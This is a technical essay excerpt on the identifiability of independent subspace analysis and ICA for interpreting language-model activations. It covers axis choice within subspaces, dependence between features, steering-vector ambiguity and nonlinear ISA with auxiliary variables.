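But the shape of this cloud is fixed, so two analysts who whiten the same data will see the same seven clusters, up to rotation or reflection. They could then agree on a rule, such as pointing the first axis at the largest cluster, and get the same axes every time. Engels and colleagues in effect provided another such rule when they measured how separable the weekday feature in GPT-2 is. They rotated the axes of the weekday plane through a range of angles, estimated the mutual information between the two coordinates at each angle, and took the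 minimum as their measure. The angle at the minimum gives the least dependent axes, which may be repeatable, but the coordinates remain dependent.

The ring and the clusters differ in symmetry. Let G be the set of rotations and reflections Q for which Qs has the same distribution as s. A rule that uses only this distribution can at best determine the axes up to a transformation in G. For the ring, G contains every rotation and reflection of the plane. For seven equal, evenly spaced clusters, it contains 14 of them, and for seven unequal clusters without mirror symmetry, it contains only the identity. Real clusters may be nearly symmetric, in which case small irregularities in the sample would determine the axes.

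### What can be reported without choosing axes

Some quantities are the same for every allowed choice of axes:

- the subspace itself;
- the part of an activation that belongs to it, AᵢWᵢx, provided the other subspaces are known too;
- the length of sᵢ in whitened coordinates, since rotations and reflections preserve length;
- the shape of the data in the subspace, up to a rotation or reflection after whitening and up to any invertible linear map before it.

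Research on vision used the length first. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in their textbook *Independent Component Analysis*, credit Teuvo Kohonen with the idea of an invariant-feature subspace, whose value for an input x is the squared length of the projection,

F(x) = (b₁ᵀx)² + … + (b_kᵀx)²,

where b₁, …, b_k are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. For example, take two filters for a striped pattern, a quarter of a cycle apart. As the stripes shift, their phase φ changes and the filters respond with a cos φ and a sin φ. Each response varies, but the sum of their squares is always a². Turning the axes inside this plane only changes which position of the stripes counts as phase zero, so the arbitrary choice of axes does no harm.

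Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, learned such subspaces from photographs by making the lengths of the projections as independent as possible. The lengths responded to a pattern regardless of its phase or small shifts in position, much like complex cells in the visual cortex. Their model treats all directions inside a subspace as equivalent, so it would not determine axes even if the data formed seven unequal clusters.

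The length discards information, though. It is the same for all seven days on the weekday ring, so we could use it to tell that a weekday is present but not which one. To distinguish the days we need the shape, which we can record as the inner products between the whitened vectors of different inputs. These inner products determine the whole set of vectors up to a rotation or reflection, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses this fact to compare language and vision models.

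### Assumptions that fix the axes

Choosing axes inside a subspace requires an added assumption, and different assumptions can give different axes for the same data. For example, four equally common clusters might lie at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). If the axes are parallel to the sides, the two coordinates are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Along the diagonals, every cluster has one coordinate equal to zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues use four points placed like this on the axes as their textbook example of variables that are uncorrelated but dependent. Assuming independence therefore gives axes parallel to the sides, while preferring sparse coordinates gives the diagonals. ISA would already have split this plane into two lines along the correct axes, so an analyst who imposed sparsity would override them.

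It is reasonable to assume sparsity if the features are rarely active. But a sparsity penalty selects directions even when they aren't, as long as some directions look sparser than others. On the ring, no direction looks sparser than another, so a penalty on the average size of the two coordinates is the same at every angle.

Non-negativity can also fix axes if it comes with a limit on energy. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, studied linear autoencoders whose neurons can't have negative activity and which minimise squared activity and squared weights. A neuron that responds to w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ needs an offset b large enough to keep its activity from going below zero. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated sources whose ranges are centred on zero, one mixed neuron uses less energy than two separate ones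 when

b² < b₁² + b₂²,

where b₁ and b₂ are the offsets of the separate neurons.

For the two coins, b₁ = b₂ = 1. Both coins sometimes show −1 together, so a neuron that adds them needs b = 2. Its squared offset is 4, compared with a total of 2 for separate neurons, so the rule favors keeping the coins separate. If we treat the two diagonals as the sources instead, each needs an offset of √2. Their sum never falls below −√2, so a neuron that adds them also needs an offset of only √2. Mixing the diagonals therefore gives a squared offset of 2, compared with a total of 4 for separate neurons. So this rule selects the sides of the square, while sparsity would select the diagonals.

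The exact condition of Dorrell and colleagues is, roughly, that the sources' joint range be close to a rectangle, so that extreme values occur in every combination. Dependent features inside one block can meet this condition, so non-negativity can help separate them where independence can't. But the result can depend heavily on rare inputs. In one of their experiments, removing a single data point changed the best representation from separate to mixed neurons. The argument also requires non-negative activations. A ReLU guarantees these by setting negative values to zero, but a transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, can take negative values.

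The simplest assumption, that features line up with individual neurons, is plausible where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, but there is evidence against it for the residual stream. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides GPT-2 Small's residual stream into blocks, replaces the contents of one block at a time with values from another input, and measures how strongly the effect of changing one piece of information, such as the previous word, is concentrated in a few blocks. On a scale where 0 means evenly spread, blocks of raw coordinates averaged 0.21, the same as blocks after a random rotation, while the paper's learned blocks averaged 0.71. If single neurons had carried this information, the raw blocks should have scored high.

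A weaker assumption is that each axis depends on only a few neurons. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that infinitely many matrices whiten the same data, and that requiring sparse weights after whitening means something different for each matrix. They show how to impose sparsity on the weights for the original coordinates instead, and add that using a sparse whitening matrix often solves the problem in practice.

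Labels can fix an axis even on a perfect ring, because they add information that the activations alone lack. One analyst can draw the axis from the average Thursday activation to the average Monday activation. Another who compares Tuesday with Saturday will get a different axis, and each axis will separate its own pair of days. Huang and Hahn object more generally that supervised methods for finding subspaces require a human to anticipate the mechanism. The axis depends on which distinction the analyst chose to label, and that distinction may not matter to the network's computation.

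### Naming an axis and steering along it

A good description of an axis is no evidence that the network uses it. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a ring and the first axis points at Monday. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and Thursday and Friday score lowest at −0.90, so a researcher might call it a "start of the week" axis. The perpendicular axis is positive for Tuesday to Thursday and negative for Friday to Sunday, which suggests "midweek versus weekend". Both names are accurate, but rotating the axes would produce two other names that fit equally well.

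Even after an assumption has fixed the axes, "the direction of a feature" can mean either the direction the feature adds to the activation or the direction we project onto to read its value. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two can be almost perpendicular. For example, if two features add unit vectors that are 5 degrees apart, reading the first without interference requires a vector perpendicular to the second, and so 85 degrees from the first. This vector must have length about 11.5 to give the right value. The paper also proves that if both vectors for a feature have length close to one, they must nearly coincide. In whitened coordinates, with perpendicular axes of length one, they are the same.

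Steering means adding a vector to the activations to change a model's output. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only an identified subspace, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge needs identified individual elements, though they leave open which guarantees are enough in practice. Some interventions don't need axes within the subspace. We can replace an activation's component in the subspace with the component from another input, or set it to zero. We can also rotate the plane containing the weekday ring by a seventh of a turn, which moves every day to a neighbouring one. Because identifying the plane doesn't rule out a reflection, we need at least one labelled example to know whether Monday moves to Tuesday or to Sunday. However, an operation such as adding 2 to the third coordinate is undefined until we choose the axes.

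Successful steering doesn't show which axis is right, because different vectors can have the same effect. For small changes, the output shifts by Jv, where v is the added vector and J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted two vectors for each of five traits, such as politeness, from the same 50 pairs of prompts. One was the difference between the two average activations and the other was a principal component. In two language models, the cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet their effects on the traits differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The effects could also be similar because neither vector changed the trait much, so the evidence is convincing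 only where steering clearly worked. This ambiguity is separate from rotation inside a block, since v₀ may point out of the subspace.

### Comparing angles before and after whitening

Suppose one coordinate of the activations has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) are about 11 degrees apart. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90 degrees apart. A researcher might call them near-duplicates before whitening and unrelated afterwards.

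A linear map D changes the inner product uᵀv into uᵀDᵀDv, which preserves all angles only if D is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling (Cain, 2026, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*). Cain inserted linear maps into trained image classifiers and compensated in the next layer, so that all predictions stayed the same. In a small network for handwritten digits, the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average, and about 80% of nearest neighbours remained. In a convolutional network, the average change was 0.05, with a similar loss of neighbours. This shows that a network's function doesn't determine the angles between its activations. But Cain chose the maps himself, and training may favour some coordinates over others, for instance by penalising large weights, so the angles may still carry information about how training arrived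 at that function.

Angles in whitened coordinates depend on the dataset, because its covariance defines the whitening, but not on the choice of whitening matrix, since any two such matrices differ only by a rotation or reflection. Whitening always makes the subspaces of independent groups perpendicular, so perpendicularity is an empirical finding about the network only in the original coordinates, where independence alone doesn't require it.

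## What happens when the groups are not independent?

The uniqueness theorem for ISA applies to any activations with finite covariance, but it separates two groups of features only if they are exactly independent, which groups of features in text and images rarely are.

### Why features depend on one another

Features with related meanings tend to occur together because they share a topic. A page about baking makes both "oven" and "butter" more likely. Other features form hierarchies. For example, a golden retriever is a dog, and a dog is an animal. *SynthSAEBench*, which gives this example, models hierarchies by switching off a child feature whenever its parent is inactive. It can also stop two children of the same parent from being active together. Huang and Hahn think this kind of exclusion is pervasive in language models. For instance, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other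 token, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it can't be Bob.

Features with unrelated meanings can be dependent too. *Priors in Time* (2025) criticises SAEs for assuming that about the same number of concepts explains an activation at every point in a text, when concepts may accumulate as the context grows. Suppose two features are independent at every position, and each is active with probability 5 per cent in the first half of a text and 15 per cent in the second. Over the whole text, each is active 10 per cent of the time, so independence would require both to be active 1 per cent of the time. The actual figure is

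(0.05² + 0.15²)/2 = 1.25 per cent.

The same calculation applies to every pair of features that become more frequent later in the text, so a single shared influence can make all of them dependent on one another.

ICA doesn't remove such dependence from real data. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) found that the 300 components ICA extracted from word embeddings were still dependent on each other.

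### One weak link merges two blocks

The two features in this example take the values 0 and 1, so their four combinations are the corners of a square. If some other pair of linear coordinates were independent, the four points would form a rectangle with sides parallel to the new axes. But a linear map sends the sides of the square to the sides of the rectangle, so the new axes can only be the old ones, reordered or rescaled. The old ones are dependent, because the features occur together 1.25 per cent of the time and independence would require exactly 1 per cent. ISA therefore treats the plane as one irreducible block, and would do so even at 1.0001 per cent.

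With more features, as long as every combination occurs, the points are the corners of a cube. The only way to split a cube is to divide the original axes into two independent sets. A chain of dependent pairs is enough to prevent this. If "oven" depends on "butter" and "butter" depends on "price", all three belong to one block, even if "oven" and "price" are independent. If a shared influence links as many features as there are dimensions, the block is the whole space, and the theorem gives no information about the directions in it.

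Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because a reliable test with enough data will reject every split that is only approximately right. About 5,200 independent inputs would be enough for the excess of 0.25 percentage points to reach two standard errors. A test on neighbouring tokens would need more, because they aren't independent samples, but language models train on trillions of tokens.

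Some dependence doesn't merge blocks, because a linear map can remove it. Suppose feature b equals a + c, where a and c are independent. If a and b add the directions w_a and w_b to the activation, then

a w_a + b w_b = a(w_a + w_b) + c w_b.

ISA would split this plane into two lines, but one of them would point along w_a + w_b, which is not the direction of either feature.

### "As independent as possible"

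Exact ISA would merge nearly everything, so methods for real data look for groups that are as independent as possible, which is how Huang and Hahn describe their method's aim. Theis warns that the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover approximate independence. When no split into groups of the required size is exactly independent, the best approximation depends on the measure of dependence and on the algorithm.

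In the test where three ICA algorithms failed to recover Theis's mixture of a plane and a line, the plane and the line were exactly independent. The only mistake was therefore to look for three separate lines, and two of the algorithms, JADE and Extended Infomax, still found the correct subspaces. If the groups are dependent, the subspaces can be wrong too.

ICA can still find the true axes when the sources are slightly dependent. Ribot and colleagues blended two independent sources with two dependent ones in varying proportions and gave ICA algorithms a million samples of each blend. The algorithms succeeded until the dependent sources made up about 60 per cent of the blend. These algorithms compared fourth-order cumulants, which are fourth moments minus what a Gaussian would produce. At 60 per cent, the terms linking the two sources were about as large as the difference between the sources'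 own cumulants.

On real data, we can't check the axes against the truth, and how methods compare can depend on the measure. Ribot and colleagues reduced recordings from 64 electrodes on a person's scalp to five dimensions and compared several methods. These included JADE and a method designed for pairwise mean independence, in which knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another. On a scale where 0 means that the fourth-order evidence fits independence perfectly, JADE's axes scored 0.54 and the other method's scored 0.56, so there was little reason to prefer either on independence. But on the corresponding scale for pairwise mean independence, JADE's axes scored 0.34 and the other method's scored 0.09.

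### Two features that never occur together

Definitions of an indivisible feature also conflict. Suppose two features lie on perpendicular axes, are never active together, and have strengths between 1 and 2 when active. All activations then lie at the origin or on one of two line segments.

ISA treats the plane as a single subspace, because no change of basis makes its coordinates independent. A sparse method with two atoms would place one along each axis, because each input can then be represented with at most one active atom.

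The definition by Engels and colleagues also gives two lines, but its exact wording matters. It considers only the inputs on which the feature is active and allows any rotation and shift of the space, which gives new coordinates a and b. The feature is reducible if a and b are independent, or if their distribution is a mixture of two parts that don't overlap,

p(a, b) = w q(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) r(a, b), with 0 < w < 1,

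where δ(b) means that b is exactly zero. In the example, the inputs that activate the first feature lie on the line b = 0 and the rest lie elsewhere, so the plane is reducible.

Engels and colleagues describe a mixture as two features that can't be active at the same time, but their formula is broader. In a plane, it requires only that some line contain a positive share of the inputs. An idealised weekday ring, with seven exact points on a circle, meets this condition because a line through any two points contains 2/7 of the inputs. Taken literally, the formula would therefore make the ring reducible. If the points are slightly blurred, no line contains a positive share and the ring is irreducible again.

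For real data, they replace this condition with a score, the largest share of inputs that fits in a narrow band. Seven exact points on a circle would score 2/7, or 29 per cent, with the band they used for weekdays. Their example of a mixture is a set of dog breeds with one axis per breed. Seven equally common breeds would score 6/7, or 86 per cent, because six of them have the value zero on the seventh's axis. The score distinguishes the mixture from the circle only by degree.

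Engels and colleagues' definition allows only rotations, which can also make it disagree with ISA. Suppose two independent features are each spread evenly over a range, and their directions are 60 degrees apart. Their activations fill a parallelogram. No rotation makes the coordinates independent, since independent coordinates would fill a rectangle, and no line contains a positive share of the inputs. The plane is therefore irreducible under their definition, but ISA splits it into the two features because it allows any invertible linear map. Whitening the data first would turn the parallelogram into a square and remove the disagreement.

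| Data in a plane | ISA | Independence or mixture, rotations only | Sparse atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exclusive features at right angles | One plane | Two lines | Two directions |
| Two independent, evenly spread features 60 degrees apart | Two lines | One plane | Depends on the penalty and the number of atoms |
| Uniform ring | One plane | One plane | Often many directions around the ring |

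The last entry reflects a pattern in which each atom responds to one stretch of a curved shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this tiling and points out that several tilings can be equally valid, so different runs may return different atoms for the same ring.

Hierarchies cause a further difficulty, because a definition that allows any linear change of basis can't distinguish them from mutually exclusive features. If "dog" is active only when "animal" is, the pair (animal, dog) takes the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the values of two exclusive features, "animal other than a dog" and "dog". A sparse method favors the exclusive version, because representing a dog then takes one active atom instead of two. This is one way to understand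 feature absorption, a problem that *SynthSAEBench* links to hierarchical features.

"Irreducible" can therefore mean different things. Huang and Hahn look for groups of features that exclude each other within a group and are independent between groups. They liken each group to an irreducible feature as Engels and colleagues define it. But a group of exclusive features, each with its own direction, is a mixture and so is reducible under that definition. The groups fit ISA's idea of irreducibility better.

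### Which definition suits which claim?

ISA is well suited to claims about replacing one part of an activation. If two blocks are independent, we can combine block 1 from one input with block 2 from another, and the resulting activations will have the same distribution as ordinary ones. This fails when a method has put mutually exclusive features in separate subspaces. Moving "Alice is the subject" into an activation where Bob is the subject could produce an activation that represents two subjects, a state the network has never been in.

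Sparse directions work well for claims about detection, such as the claim that an atom responds to mentions of dogs. It doesn't matter for such a claim whether other atoms exclude that atom or depend on it.

Engels and colleagues want to make a third kind of claim, that one object or concept needs several dimensions. They count latitude and longitude as separate features because the two may be independent, although they always occur together. Even latitude and longitude are unlikely to be exactly independent, since the world's cities don't fill a rectangle on the map. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how far a feature is from splitting, and acknowledge that the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective.

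We can't tell from any of these definitions whether the network uses the parts separately. A network that computes distances between cities has to combine latitude and longitude, even if they are independent. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on computation instead. They fix a set of prompts, such as 49 questions that add a number of days to a weekday, and look for a subspace where replacing the contents with those from any other prompt always produces the other prompt's answer. The subspace is reducible if it divides into two perpendicular subspaces that each have this property, and if adding the outputs from the two parts gives the same answer as processing them together. They didn't adopt this as their main definition because it requires someone to choose the prompts, which rules out unsupervised discovery. That limitation may be acceptable when the claim is about what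 the network computes.

### Sources that share their strength

When ISA returns one large block, a more specific model of the dependence may still identify directions inside it. One such model gives all sources a common random strength τ,

sᵢ = τηᵢ,

where the ηᵢ are independent of each other and of τ, with mean zero and variance one. In photographs, for example, high contrast can strengthen the responses of many filters at once. The sources are uncorrelated but dependent. If τ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, then E[s₁²s₂²] = E[τ⁴] = 8.5, whereas independence would require (E[τ²])² = 6.25.

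In *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, Mesters and Zwiernik (2022) prove that the individual axes are generally still identifiable, up to order and sign. This is because any fourth-order moment in which some source appears an odd number of times is zero, and a rotation generally breaks this pattern. Their result extends to models in which each source has its own strength and some of these strengths are related. One such model, topographic ICA, arranges the sources on a grid and gives neighbours related strengths.

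The main exception is when the ηᵢ are Gaussian and share a single τ. The distribution then looks the same in every direction, as in Hyvärinen and Köster's test data, and only the subspace is identifiable. If the strengths of the sources vary separately, the axes can become identifiable again.

Pairwise mean independence covers all these models, but identifying the sources under it requires more than non-Gaussianity. In an example from Ribot and colleagues, points are spread evenly over a square, and both the coordinates along the sides and those along the diagonals satisfy the condition. Fourth-order cumulants alone can identify the axes only if each source has a different fourth-order cumulant. In their experiments, the number of random starting points the search needed to find the true sources also grew about tenfold with each added dimension, which would make the method unusable for activations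 with hundreds of coordinates.

Features in text often violate even this weaker condition. When one of two mutually exclusive features is active, the expected value of the other drops to zero. A topic makes related features more likely to be present, which raises their expected values. In the shared-strength model, by contrast, when one source has a large value, its neighbours are also likely to be far from zero, but their signs can't be predicted from it.

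### Trees

Another model lets sources depend on each other along the branches of a tree. Bach and Jordan (2013), in *Tree-dependent Component Analysis*, look for the linear map and the tree that together minimise

I(s₁, …, sₘ) − Σ I(sᵤ, sᵥ),

where the first term is the total dependence among all sources and the sum runs over pairs joined by a branch. The difference is zero if the tree accounts for all of the dependence.

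As in ICA, the order and scale of the sources stay open. Bach and Jordan identify one further ambiguity, which is that we can add any multiple of a parent to a leaf, a source at the end of a branch, without changing the fit. If "golden retriever" is a leaf below "dog", the model can't distinguish its value g from g + μd, where d is the value of "dog". Since

d w_d + g w_g = d(w_d − μw_g) + (g + μd)w_g,

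the direction that the leaf adds to the activation stays the same, while the parent's direction changes. The plane they span is still fixed. With only two sources, each is a leaf of the other, and the model identifies nothing but their plane.

In simulations with 16 sources and 4,000 samples, the better of the two estimators got about 5 per cent of the branches wrong. The simulated data followed the tree model exactly, but mutually exclusive siblings violate it because they remain dependent given their parent. For example, once we know that an animal is present, learning that it is a dog rules out a cat.

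### Independence given a third variable

Sometimes we can observe the influence that makes features dependent. In the example with two halves of a text, the features are independent within each half. If the mixing matrix is the same in both halves, we can run ICA on either half and identify both directions, by Comon's theorem. From the pooled data, we could identify only the irreducible plane that contains them.

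A third variable can help even with Gaussian sources, which ordinary ICA can't separate. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices holding the variances of the sources in the two halves. The covariances of the activations are then Σ₁ = AD₁Aᵀ and Σ₂ = AD₂Aᵀ, and

Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = A(D₂D₁⁻¹)A⁻¹.

The columns of A are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the eigenvalues are the ratios by which the variances changed. Every direction is identifiable up to scale if all the ratios differ, but if two sources have the same ratio, only the plane they span is identifiable. A common strength τ multiplies all the variances by the same factor, so it leaves Gaussian sources undetermined.

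The method works only if the observed variable accounts for the dependence. If the features also become more frequent within each half, they are still dependent there. Dividing the text into smaller pieces leaves fewer samples in each.

### Choosing a threshold or a block size

An analyst can group components by how strongly they depend on each other, without assuming a particular form of dependence. *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information* does this with an electrocardiogram of a pregnant woman and finds a cluster of five channels for the mother's heart and another of two for the fetus's. *MIC* (2008) describes a similar procedure, which joins the most dependent components first and continues until all are in one group. The analyst then chooses the level at which the clusters make the most physiological sense. That choice is reasonable when we know there are two hearts,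 but we seldom know how many groups of features a language model should have.

Suppose the only appreciable dependences among four features are 0.06 nats between A and B, 0.02 between B and C, and 0.005 between C and D (a nat is the unit of mutual information with natural logarithms). If we merge every pair whose mutual information exceeds 0.05 nats, we get one plane and two lines. A threshold of 0.01 gives a three-dimensional block and a line, and 0.001 puts all four features in one block. Huang and Hahn also merge subspaces by a threshold on mutual information, so their block sizes also depend on the threshold they choose.

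The starting block size also matters, because weak dependences add up. Two features that are active 5 per cent of the time in the first half of a text and 15 per cent in the second share about 0.0004 nats of mutual information. Two groups of ten such features share about 0.03 nats. With a threshold of 0.001 nats, an analyst who starts from single features would merge none of them, while one who starts from blocks of ten would merge both blocks. Fixing the block size in advance removes the need for a threshold, but it splits any larger irreducible block and may combine smaller ones that are independent.

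Drawing the dependences as a tree doesn't settle where to divide the components into groups either. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* links 150 of its components by a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest connections that join them all without a loop. The tree keeps 149 of the 11,175 possible pairs, and the procedure returns a tree whether or not the dependence is tree-shaped. The full order in which groups merge is more informative, because it shows how far the threshold can move before a group changes. A group that stays the same between thresholds of 0.001 and 0.05 nats depends less on the analyst's choice than one that exists only between 0.010 and 0.012.

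## Does uniqueness survive nonlinear mixing?

ISA's uniqueness theorem assumes that an invertible matrix maps the sources s to the activation x. This is implausible if the sources are the circumstances behind a text, such as its topic or its author's mood, because they affect the activation through the writing of the text and then through many nonlinear layers. If we replace the matrix with a mixing map f that can be any smooth invertible function, so that x = f(s), independence no longer determines the sources, even if none of them is Gaussian and the data are unlimited.

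Some additional ambiguity is unavoidable and does little harm. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, so are s₁³ and exp(s₂), so independence doesn't determine the scale on which a source varies. At best, we can recover each source up to order and an invertible function of that source alone. For groups, the corresponding goal is to recover each group up to an invertible, possibly nonlinear map of the whole group, but independence doesn't guarantee even this.

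### Turning any data into independent variables

The reason is a construction that Darmois published in 1952, as Hyvärinen and colleagues recount. Take any two observed variables with a smooth joint density and define

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁),  y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The value y₁ is the share of all data points with a smaller first coordinate, so it is uniform between 0 and 1. The value y₂ is the share of points with a smaller second coordinate, among those with the same x₁. It is uniform for every x₁, so it is independent of y₁.

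For example, let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂. Linear ICA would recover both sources. But wherever s₁ + s₂ is at most 1, the construction gives

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2,  y₂ = s₁/(s₁ + s₂),

and similar formulas apply elsewhere. It turns the sources (0.3, 0.1) into (0.08, 0.75), and (0.1, 0.3) into (0.08, 0.25). An analyst who trusted y₁ and y₂ would conclude that these two inputs differ in one variable, when both sources have changed. No test on the distribution would reveal the mistake, because y₁ and y₂ are independent and uniform, exactly like the true sources.

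Starting with x₂ instead of x₁ generally gives a different answer, and we can mix the variables in either answer further while keeping them independent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this. We transform each uniform variable into a Gaussian, rotate the pair by any angle, and transform the results back into uniform variables. The rotated Gaussians are still independent, so the final variables are too. Rotating by 45 degrees takes (0.08, 0.75) to about (0.07, 0.30). *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) shows how to construct families of such solutions, and that there are always infinitely many if the mixing map is unrestricted.

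Non-Gaussian sources are enough to fix the axes in the linear case, but they don't help when the mixing is nonlinear, because a function applied to a single variable can give it any distribution.

### Why groups don't help

Asking only for independent groups, rather than independent sources, does not restore uniqueness, because Darmois's construction works on any data with a smooth density, including data whose sources depend on each other. Suppose the true groups are (s₁, s₂) and (s₃, s₄). We can turn the activations into four independent uniform variables, pair them in any way, and run the construction backwards to give each pair the distribution of a true group. This gives two independent groups with the same internal dependence as the true ones, although every recovered variable may mix all four sources. Gresele and colleagues note that when samples are independent of one another, no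 assumption about the distribution of the sources is enough by itself to guarantee uniqueness.

Irreducibility, which made linear ISA unique, also no longer guarantees uniqueness under nonlinear mixing. For example, suppose the data form a slightly blurred ring whose radius doesn't depend on the angle. No linear map splits this plane into independent parts, but a nonlinear map can, by replacing the two coordinates with the angle and the radius. Similarly, Darmois's construction can split any block with a smooth density into independent one-dimensional parts, in many different ways.

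To recover anything, we therefore need either more information than a pile of activations or a restriction on the mixing map.

### A third variable that changes the sources

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, add an observed variable u, such as a time, a class label or the previous observation. The sources must be independent once u is known, so that

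log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u),

and the mixing map must stay the same for every u. A third variable already helped with Gaussian sources under linear mixing, where two values of u could be enough. Nonlinear mixing requires many more.

To see why, suppose an analyst finds another set of variables y that are also independent given u, and write each true source as a function sᵢ = vᵢ(y). Compare the log density at some value of u with its value at a baseline u₀. The terms that describe how f stretches space are the same for both, so they cancel. What remains must be a sum of functions of single y's, which means that its mixed derivative for any two of them, yⱼ and yₖ, is zero:

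Σᵢ [Δqᵢ″ · (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ) + Δqᵢ′ · ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ] = 0.

Here Δqᵢ′ and Δqᵢ″ are the changes in the first and second derivatives of qᵢ between u₀ and u. At each point, the equation has 2n unknowns, namely n products and n second derivatives of the vᵢ. Each additional value of u gives another linear equation in the same unknowns.

The variability condition requires that, at every point, there are 2n + 1 values of u (a baseline and 2n others) that give 2n linearly independent equations. All the unknowns must then be zero, so no source depends on both yⱼ and yₖ. Because the maps are smooth and invertible, each recovered variable matches the same source everywhere. The analyst has therefore found the true sources, up to their order and an invertible function of each.

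Many values of u aren't enough if its effect on the sources is too simple. Suppose every source is Gaussian with mean zero and u changes only the variances. With λ = 1/σ², the changes are Δq′ = −sΔλ and Δq″ = −Δλ, and their ratio is always s. Each source then contributes one independent direction to the equations instead of two, so the condition fails however many values u has. A weaker theorem shows that with n + 1 suitable values of u, we can recover the squares of the sources, but not their signs, up to a linear map. Ordinary ICA can undo that map if the sources are also independent overall. Khemakhem and colleagues removed the need for overall independence in 2020. Hyvärinen and colleagues' review calls these the strongest results based on changing distributions.

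Gaussians satisfy the condition if their mean and variance vary separately. Changing the mean moves the pair (q′, q″) along (1, 0) and changing the variance moves it along (s, 1), and these directions are never parallel. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner say that Gaussians whose mean and variance both change are also too simple, but this seems to be a mistake.

The variable u also can't be a function of the activations, and this constraint matters more for interpretability. If x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and we take u = x₁, then s₁ = u − s₂, so fixing u makes the sources dependent. The same happens if u is x₁ plus noise. We therefore can't cluster the activations and use the cluster labels as u. If that worked, it would contradict Darmois's construction, since the labels add no information to the data he started from.

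To estimate the sources, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner trained a network to distinguish true pairs (x, u) from pairs in which they had shuffled u. They tested this on 65,536 data points from five artificial sources, mixed by a random three-layer network. On this small problem, their more general method performed about as well as an earlier one designed for time series.

### The same result for subspaces

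*Nonlinear ISA with Auxiliary Variables for Learning Speech Representations* (Setlur, Poczos and Black, 2020) extends this to n sources of d dimensions each. The sources must be independent of each other given the auxiliary variable u, but the coordinates within a source may depend on one another. The paper proves that if 2·n·d + 1 values of u change the sources' distributions in sufficiently different ways, the sources can be recovered up to their order and an invertible map of each source's d coordinates.

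For twelve blocks of 64 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, this would require 2 × 768 + 1 = 1,537 values of u. Treating the 768 coordinates as single sources would require just as many, so grouping them into blocks doesn't reduce the number needed.

Changing u can alter the slope of each log density and the rate at which that slope varies as we move in a direction z. The variability condition for groups requires these changes to span all 2·n·d dimensions for every nonzero z. This rules out a block made of two parts that are independent given u, because moving along one part never affects the slope along the other. The condition includes a form of irreducibility, although Setlur and colleagues don't describe it that way.

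The proof is only a sketch, and it has two gaps. It takes coordinates yⱼ and yₖ from different recovered groups, assumes that every source changes with yⱼ, and concludes that no source changes with yₖ. But if no source changed with yₖ, the map from y to the sources wouldn't be invertible, so the assumption can't be right as stated. We can repair this step by treating the sources that don't change with yⱼ separately, provided the variability condition allows a different direction z for each source. It then follows that no source changes with both coordinates, which is what the theorem requires.

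The other gap is that the sketch works at only one point at a time. For single sources, smoothness prevented the matching from changing between regions. But Setlur and colleagues require their functions to be invertible and differentiable only almost everywhere, so two groups could swap at a boundary between regions. The theorem is plausible under stronger smoothness assumptions, but the sketch doesn't fully prove it.

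In the application to speech, u is the time frame. Because the data are finite, the method also penalises dependence between the recovered groups. This penalty pools all values of u, whereas the theorem assumes independence only at each value. If the true sources are dependent overall, the penalty can pull the solution away from them. The evaluation measured how useful the representations were for speaker verification and phoneme recognition. It couldn't check whether they matched the true sources, which weren't available for the recordings.

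### Pairs that share part of their content

Another kind of extra information is a second observation that shares some of its sources with the first. In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues studied pairs

x = f(c, s),  x′ = f(c, s′),

where the content c is the same in both and the style s differs. Two versions of a photograph with different colours are an example. They train an encoder with as many outputs as c has dimensions to give the same output for both members of a pair, while spreading the outputs over all inputs as evenly as possible. An encoder that used style would give different outputs for some pairs. One that ignored part of the content couldn't fill all its output dimensions. The best encoder therefore returns an invertible function of c.

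This property is called block identifiability, because we recover the shared block as a whole but learn nothing about the axes inside it. The content variables may depend on each other in any way, as long as none determines another. The style may also depend on the content, which ISA doesn't allow.

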